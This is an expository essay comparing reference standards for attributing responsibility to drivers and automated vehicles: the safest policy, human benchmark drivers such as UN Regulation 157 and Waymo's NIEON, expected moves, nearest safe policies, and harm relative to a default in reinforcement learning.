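Suppose two cars speed up in the same way and only one crashes. Under the usual definition, only the car that crashed can be responsible, because the other caused no harm. Gladyshev and colleagues judge both cars the same way because they took the same risk. They point out that the law already punishes some risks even when no harm results, such as reckless driving or leaving a gun where a child can reach it.

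Niu and colleagues' replay starts from an accident, but the calculation works just as well without one. A driver who goes fast on the Road when they could have parked adds 0.02 to the risk, whether or not the vehicle later crashes. Counting trips without a crash also gives investigators far more evidence, because at a risk of 0.005% per trip, a crash happens on average once every 20,000 trips.

The choice of standard matters even more if a driver can be responsible for risk without causing harm. If every risk above the minimum counts, drivers are responsible for some risk whenever they are not parked, even on journeys that end safely. It is then hard to avoid adding a tolerance or using a more realistic standard.

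### Changing what the safest policy may do

The objection about parking is that the safest policy may demand inaction. Cano Córdoba and colleagues deal with it by restricting the comparison to a set Π of acceptable policies:

$$P_{\min|\Pi}(s)=\min_{\pi\in\Pi}P_{\pi}(s).$$

In their pedestrian case study, Π leaves out policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. They say this avoids "unfair comparison with unrealistic policies". Excluding the car park has the same effect in Gladyshev and colleagues' example. Keeping the present speed becomes the safest remaining option, so only speeding up adds to the risk. (The restriction would also lower the intention quotient of the car that keeps its speed from 0.2 to 0.)

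The 15-metre distance suits the simulation, where the car never exceeds 5 metres per second and so needs at least three seconds to cover it. At 50 km/h a car covers it in about one second, so a rule for ordinary traffic would need different numbers. A blanket ban on stopping would also be too strict, because a careful driver might well pull over in thick fog.

Each exclusion can only raise the lowest risk in the set, and so can only reduce the risk that the agent appears to have added. If the investigator excludes everything except what the agent did, the agent can never be at fault. The reasons for an exclusion therefore need to be independent of the case, and ideally the investigator should settle them before looking at the accident.

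A second objection is that the safest policy may use information the agent lacked. This objection also applies to the intention quotient. The 15-metre rule does not resolve it, because the rule depends on the pedestrian's actual position. One could instead allow only policies that respond to what the agent's sensors detected.

Suppose the driver in the fog has three steps left and good reason to think there is only a 5% chance of being at the Edge. Keeping steady carries a risk of 0.014 on the Road and 0.271 at the Edge, while braking carries 0.024 and 0.204. On average, keeping steady has a risk of 0.027 and braking has a risk of 0.033, so keeping steady is the safest choice given what the driver knows. If the vehicle was in fact at the Edge, an investigator who compares the driver with a policy based on the vehicle's true position will find 0.067 of avoidable risk.

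Gladyshev and colleagues' knowledge requirement does not prevent this driver from being held responsible. If we treat the rest of the journey as one step, the driver knows that braking would keep the risk below 0.271 in either position. That is enough to make the driver responsible if the vehicle was at the Edge, however unlikely that position seemed. Their definition depends on which possibilities an agent can rule out, regardless of how probable the others are. Comparing average risks under the driver's reasonable beliefs would avoid this problem.

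### Human reference drivers

The safest policy reacts at once, but a person needs time to notice a danger and move a foot to the brake. A fair standard for people has to include that delay.

European rules for automated vehicles already use such a standard. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. As Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) explain in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, it requires a system to minimise risk at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver could, so the standard is limited to what such a driver could achieve. The regulation includes two computer models of this driver to help decide whether a crash was preventable.

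The first model responds to a *cut-in*, when a car from the next lane moves in front. Its reaction starts once that car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its own lane. The model allows 0.4 seconds for perceiving the risk and another 0.75 seconds before braking can begin. It then brakes if a collision is less than two seconds away, and takes 0.6 seconds to reach its full deceleration of 7.6 metres per second squared. The second model brakes earlier and more gently, in proportion to the danger.

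Suppose we use the first model's timings for an obstacle that appears 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 54 km/h:

| Driver | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
| Starts braking at once, at 54 km/h | 19 metres |
| Starts braking after 1.15 seconds, at 54 km/h | 36 metres |
| Starts braking after 1.15 seconds, at 36 km/h | 21 metres |

If a car hits an obstacle that a competent and careful driver would also have hit, the crash was unpreventable by that human standard once the obstacle appeared, even if a driver with instant reactions would have stopped in time. But a driver with ordinary human reactions would have avoided the crash at a lower speed. Judging only the reaction therefore overlooks the possibility that the car was already going too fast.

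Olleja and colleagues tested whether the two models behave like competent and careful drivers. They took 38 near-crashes from a large study that recorded ordinary people's driving in the United States. In each, another vehicle cut in and the driver braked. They removed the driver's braking from the record, let the car continue at a constant speed, and let each model control when the car braked. The first model generally reacted later than the real drivers and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The second generally braked much earlier than the drivers, and Olleja and colleagues call it overly careful.

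The real drivers avoided a crash in all 38 cases, so the sample could make people look better than they are. This probably explains little of the difference, since only three of the 685 events the sample came from were crashes. A more serious limit is that the test covers only cut-ins where the driver braked instead of steering away. Still, a driver could escape blame for a crash because the first model would also have crashed, even though most attentive drivers would have avoided it.

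Waymo compares its driverless taxis with a stricter reference called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), which Waymo (2022) describes as a driver who is never distracted or tired. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, acknowledge that no such person exists. They reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated what would have happened if Waymo's system or the NIEON driver had replaced the road user who had to respond to somebody else's dangerous move.

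| Outcome in 16 simulated conflicts | Waymo's system | NIEON driver |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Serious injury risk removed | 93% | 84% |

Waymo's system prevented two more of the 16 collisions than NIEON did, which is weak evidence that it prevents more collisions in general. The injury result is more consistent, because the system's collision avoidance led to a lower risk of serious injury than NIEON's in every simulated event. Both results depend on the reconstructions, and Waymo's own researchers ran the simulations.

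The choice of standard can also change the verdict on a real crash. Six of the 16 collisions were unpreventable for the responding driver if NIEON is the standard, but only four were if Waymo's system is. In at least two of these crashes, then, the responding driver would be blameless by the human standard but not by the machine's.

The human standard can be too lenient for an automated car. Suppose a car that normally brakes within 0.2 seconds once takes 1.2 seconds because of a software fault, and hits somebody. If an attentive person would have been just as slow, the car meets the human standard, even though the manufacturer should repair the fault. Comparing the car with its own usual performance would reveal the fault.

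NIEON also covers only the response to a conflict. The simulated driver enters each conflict with the speed and position of the system under test, so the comparison leaves out how the system got into the conflict. In an earlier set of Waymo simulations, much of the safety came from not creating the danger. Waymo's system avoided every collision when it replaced the road user who had started the crash. When it replaced the road user who had to respond, it prevented 82% of the collisions and made another 10% less severe.

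### The expected move

People often judge each other by what they expected the other person to do. For example, standing still is normal in a supermarket aisle but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) build a measure on this idea in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*. They call the expected action the *move de rigueur* and measure how many safe options an agent took away from someone else by departing from it.

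Let F_j(a) be the size of the set of accelerations that agent j could choose without colliding when agent i takes action a. If μ is agent i's expected move, the measure is essentially

$$\mathrm{FeAR}_{i,j}=\frac{F_j(\mu)-F_j(a)}{F_j(\mu)},$$

limited to the range from −1 to 1. A positive value means that agent i left agent j fewer safe options than expected, and a negative value means that it left more. An agent that makes the expected move always scores zero.

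In one example, a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and the pedestrian slows down. If the expected move is to keep the same speed and direction, the robot removes 30% of the pedestrian's safe options and scores 0.3. The pedestrian gives the robot 10% more safe options and scores −0.1. Slowing down does not always help. In another example, two agents' paths cross, and one scores 0.1 for slowing down, because it stays in the other's way, but −0.2 for speeding up and getting clear.

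Changing the expected move can reverse the verdict. George and colleagues simulate one agent walking towards two others. Agents who step aside score below zero, as if they had done a favour, when everyone expects people to hold their course. If everyone instead expects people to step aside, those who hold their course score above zero.

This standard is less demanding of people than the safest policy, and it can be used to identify behaviour that is better than expected. Under *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a set of formal driving rules, a vehicle that departs from its prescribed response is responsible if a collision follows. George and colleagues object that some departures help other road users, and their measure can give credit for these.

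But the measure counts options instead of probabilities, so removing an escape route that nobody would ever use can count as much as removing the obvious one. It can also miss harm that two agents cause together. If two agents accelerate from opposite sides towards a third, who cannot escape either of them, each scores zero, because the other would have hit the third agent anyway.

George and colleagues leave open who should decide what behaviour to expect, but suggest involving experts from several fields and the people affected. If the expected behaviour is just what most people do, a common bad habit such as speeding becomes the standard.

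### The smallest sufficient change

Another possible standard is the policy closest to the agent's own that would have been safe enough. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) describes a method of this kind from *Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes*, by Kobialka and colleagues (2025), which looks for the smallest changes to a strategy that make it reach desirable states with high probability. For a safety constraint, the corresponding problem is

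$$\min_{\sigma}\;d(\sigma,\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P^{\sigma}(\tau\le T)\le\delta,$$

where π is the agent's policy, d measures the distance between two policies, and δ is the highest acceptable risk.

The vehicle that cannot park illustrates this. A driver who goes fast on the Road and holds at the Edge crashes within 100 steps with probability 99.97%. The distance is the number of states in which the driver would have to act differently. If the limit on this risk is 90%, set high because the vehicle is so dangerous, braking at the Edge is enough. It reduces the risk to 84%, while going slowly and still holding would leave it at 98.8%. The driver is therefore at fault for holding but not for going fast. If the limit is 70%, the driver has to change both habits, and if it is 50%, none of the four stationary policies is safe enough.

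This standard never requires more caution than is needed to meet the limit, and the result shows the driver what to change. *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (2023) applies the same idea to games without chance, looking for the winning strategy nearest to a losing one. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) reverses the roles of the two quantities by allowing at most k changes to a recorded series of actions and finding the best outcome those changes could have achieved. The algorithm works backwards, as in dynamic programming, and at each step either keeps the recorded action or uses one of the remaining changes.

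One drawback of using the nearest safe policy as a standard of blame is that it depends on how the agent already behaves. A second driver, who goes slowly and brakes at the Edge, has a risk of 62%, which already meets the 90% limit, so this driver's reference policy is their own. The first driver's reference policy has a risk of 84%. If the second driver started going fast, their risk would rise by 22 percentage points, but they would still meet the standard. The way distance is measured is also a choice. Counting states treats every change as equally difficult, though braking earlier may be much easier for a person than steering around an obstacle.

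### Harm compared with a default

All the comparisons so far use the reference to judge past behaviour, but it can also shape how an agent learns. Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, train vehicles that sometimes start in situations where no action can avoid a collision. A learning algorithm that penalises every violation equally keeps raising the penalty for violations the vehicle cannot prevent. Vaskov et al. therefore penalise only harm beyond what a default policy μ, such as braking hard, would have caused.

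In simplified form, the harm caused by a policy π from a state s is

$$H(s)=E\Big[\big(G^{\pi}-(G^{\mu})^{+}\big)^{+}\Big].$$

Here G^π is the worst violation that follows under π, with later violations discounted, and G^μ is the worst one that would have followed under the default. Values below zero mean the constraint was satisfied. The symbol x⁺ means x if x is positive and zero otherwise, so the agent has no duty to be safer than a default that already avoids violations.

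The comparison uses the same hidden variables for both policies, as in a structural causal model, so the amount of harm can depend on which causal model is chosen. Vaskov and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments because their simulator records every random event and can replay them all exactly.

They also tested weaker versions. One requires only that the agent's average violation over all starting positions be no worse than the default's. An agent can satisfy this by driving more safely in some places and more dangerously in others. Another compares the two in every state but still averages over chance events.

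In the first task, a small rover had to drive around a U-shaped corridor with uncertain grip, and the default was to brake and steer towards the centre. In the second, a lorry had to park its trailer, and the default was to brake without changing the wheel angle. Each test used 20,000 starting states, including many from which the default would fail. "Success" in the table means reaching the goal safely from a state from which the default would have stayed safe.

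| Constraint used in training | Rover: success | Rover: harm | Trailer: success | Trailer: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An existing method, without a default | 95% | 6% | 90% | 18% |
| No worse than the default overall | 96% | 6% | 79% | 23% |
| No worse on average in each state | 97% | 5% | 90% | 14% |
| No harm, measured by severity | 96% | 5% | 93% | 11% |
| No harm, measured by probability | 99% | 2% | 93% | 17% |

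The harm constraints did best, although which version caused the least harm depended on the task. Success and harm were measured against the same default that the agents trained with, which favours these methods. In the parking task, however, the severity version also had the fewest and least severe violations overall, and these measures do not depend on the default.

The default was not the safest policy, since trained agents sometimes avoided a violation from states where the default could not. Vaskov and colleagues note that a default with evasive steering would do better in the parking task. The default's shortfall matters more for blame than for training. If braking would have caused a collision that steering would have avoided, an agent that brakes causes no harm by this definition, even though it failed to choose the safest option.

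Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a less aggressive action as the reference, for instance medication instead of surgery. If Y(a) is a patient's outcome after treatment a, the *harm rate* in state x is the proportion of patients who would have done better with the reference treatment a′:

$$\mathrm{HR}(x;a,a')=\Pr\big(Y(a)<Y(a')\mid x\big).$$

In one example, four patients each need treatment twice. Operating both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but the harm rate is one half, because in half of the cases the patient would have done better with medication. Operating only the first time lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to one quarter. The algorithm makes this trade by subtracting β times the harm rate from each outcome, where β is the weight the designer gives to avoiding harm.

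The reference can also be a whole policy π⁰, such as current medical practice. The harm rate in state x then compares the action the new policy chooses there with the action π⁰ would choose. A hospital could use this to look for a better policy that leaves few patients worse off than they would be under current practice.

No patient receives both treatments at the same moment, so the data do not show how the two outcomes are correlated. Li and colleagues assume a correlation ρ and recommend trying several values. Suppose surgery is better by one unit on average and each outcome has a standard deviation of one. With their formula for normally distributed outcomes, the harm rate is 24% if ρ is 0 and 1.3% if ρ is 0.9.

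In simulations, their method caused the least harm of the policies they compared, though its average outcome was usually slightly worse. They then applied it to records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four combinations of drugs. The table gives the estimates for ρ = 0.

| Policy | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment in the records | 3.35 | 38% |
| Learned without regard to harm | 6.06 | 27% |
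| Learned with β = 3 | 5.32 | 12% |
| Learned with β = 7 | 5.10 | 6.5% |

With β = 7, the harm rate falls by three quarters and the average outcome by 16%. The results are similar for the other values of ρ tested. But the harm rate of the policy that ignores harm is 26.8% for every ρ, even though the formula for estimating it depends on ρ. The assumed value of ρ seems to have been varied during training but kept fixed for the evaluation. If so, the table shows that the learned policies are not very sensitive to ρ, but not how uncertain the harm rates themselves are.

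### One crash, several standards

The choice of reference can change the shares of responsibility, as the example of the car and the lorry at the slippery crossing shows. The car had been speeding and neither driver braked. With the joint safest policy as the reference, the car's share was 0.75 and the lorry's was 0.25.

Now suppose the lorry driver saw the car so late that no competent and careful person could have braked in time. Under a human standard, the lorry's reference action is then to carry on. The car adds all of the risk. Its speeding raises the risk from 0 to 0.4, because only the car can still brake, and its failure to brake raises it from 0.4 to 1.

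Suppose instead that the lorry driver had enough time, but nearly everybody speeds on this road and the investigator treats speeding as the expected move. The car's first action then adds nothing, and only the failures to brake count. These added 0.55 for the car and 0.25 for the lorry.

| Reference behaviour | Car | Lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Safest joint policy | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Careful people, with too little time for the lorry to brake | 1 | 0 |
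| Usual driving on a road where people speed, with time to brake | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Usual driving on such a road, with too little time for either to brake | undefined | undefined |

In the last row, both drivers followed the reference behaviour exactly, so there is no added risk to divide between them. Yet the crash was certain, and there would have been no danger if the car had kept to the speed limit.
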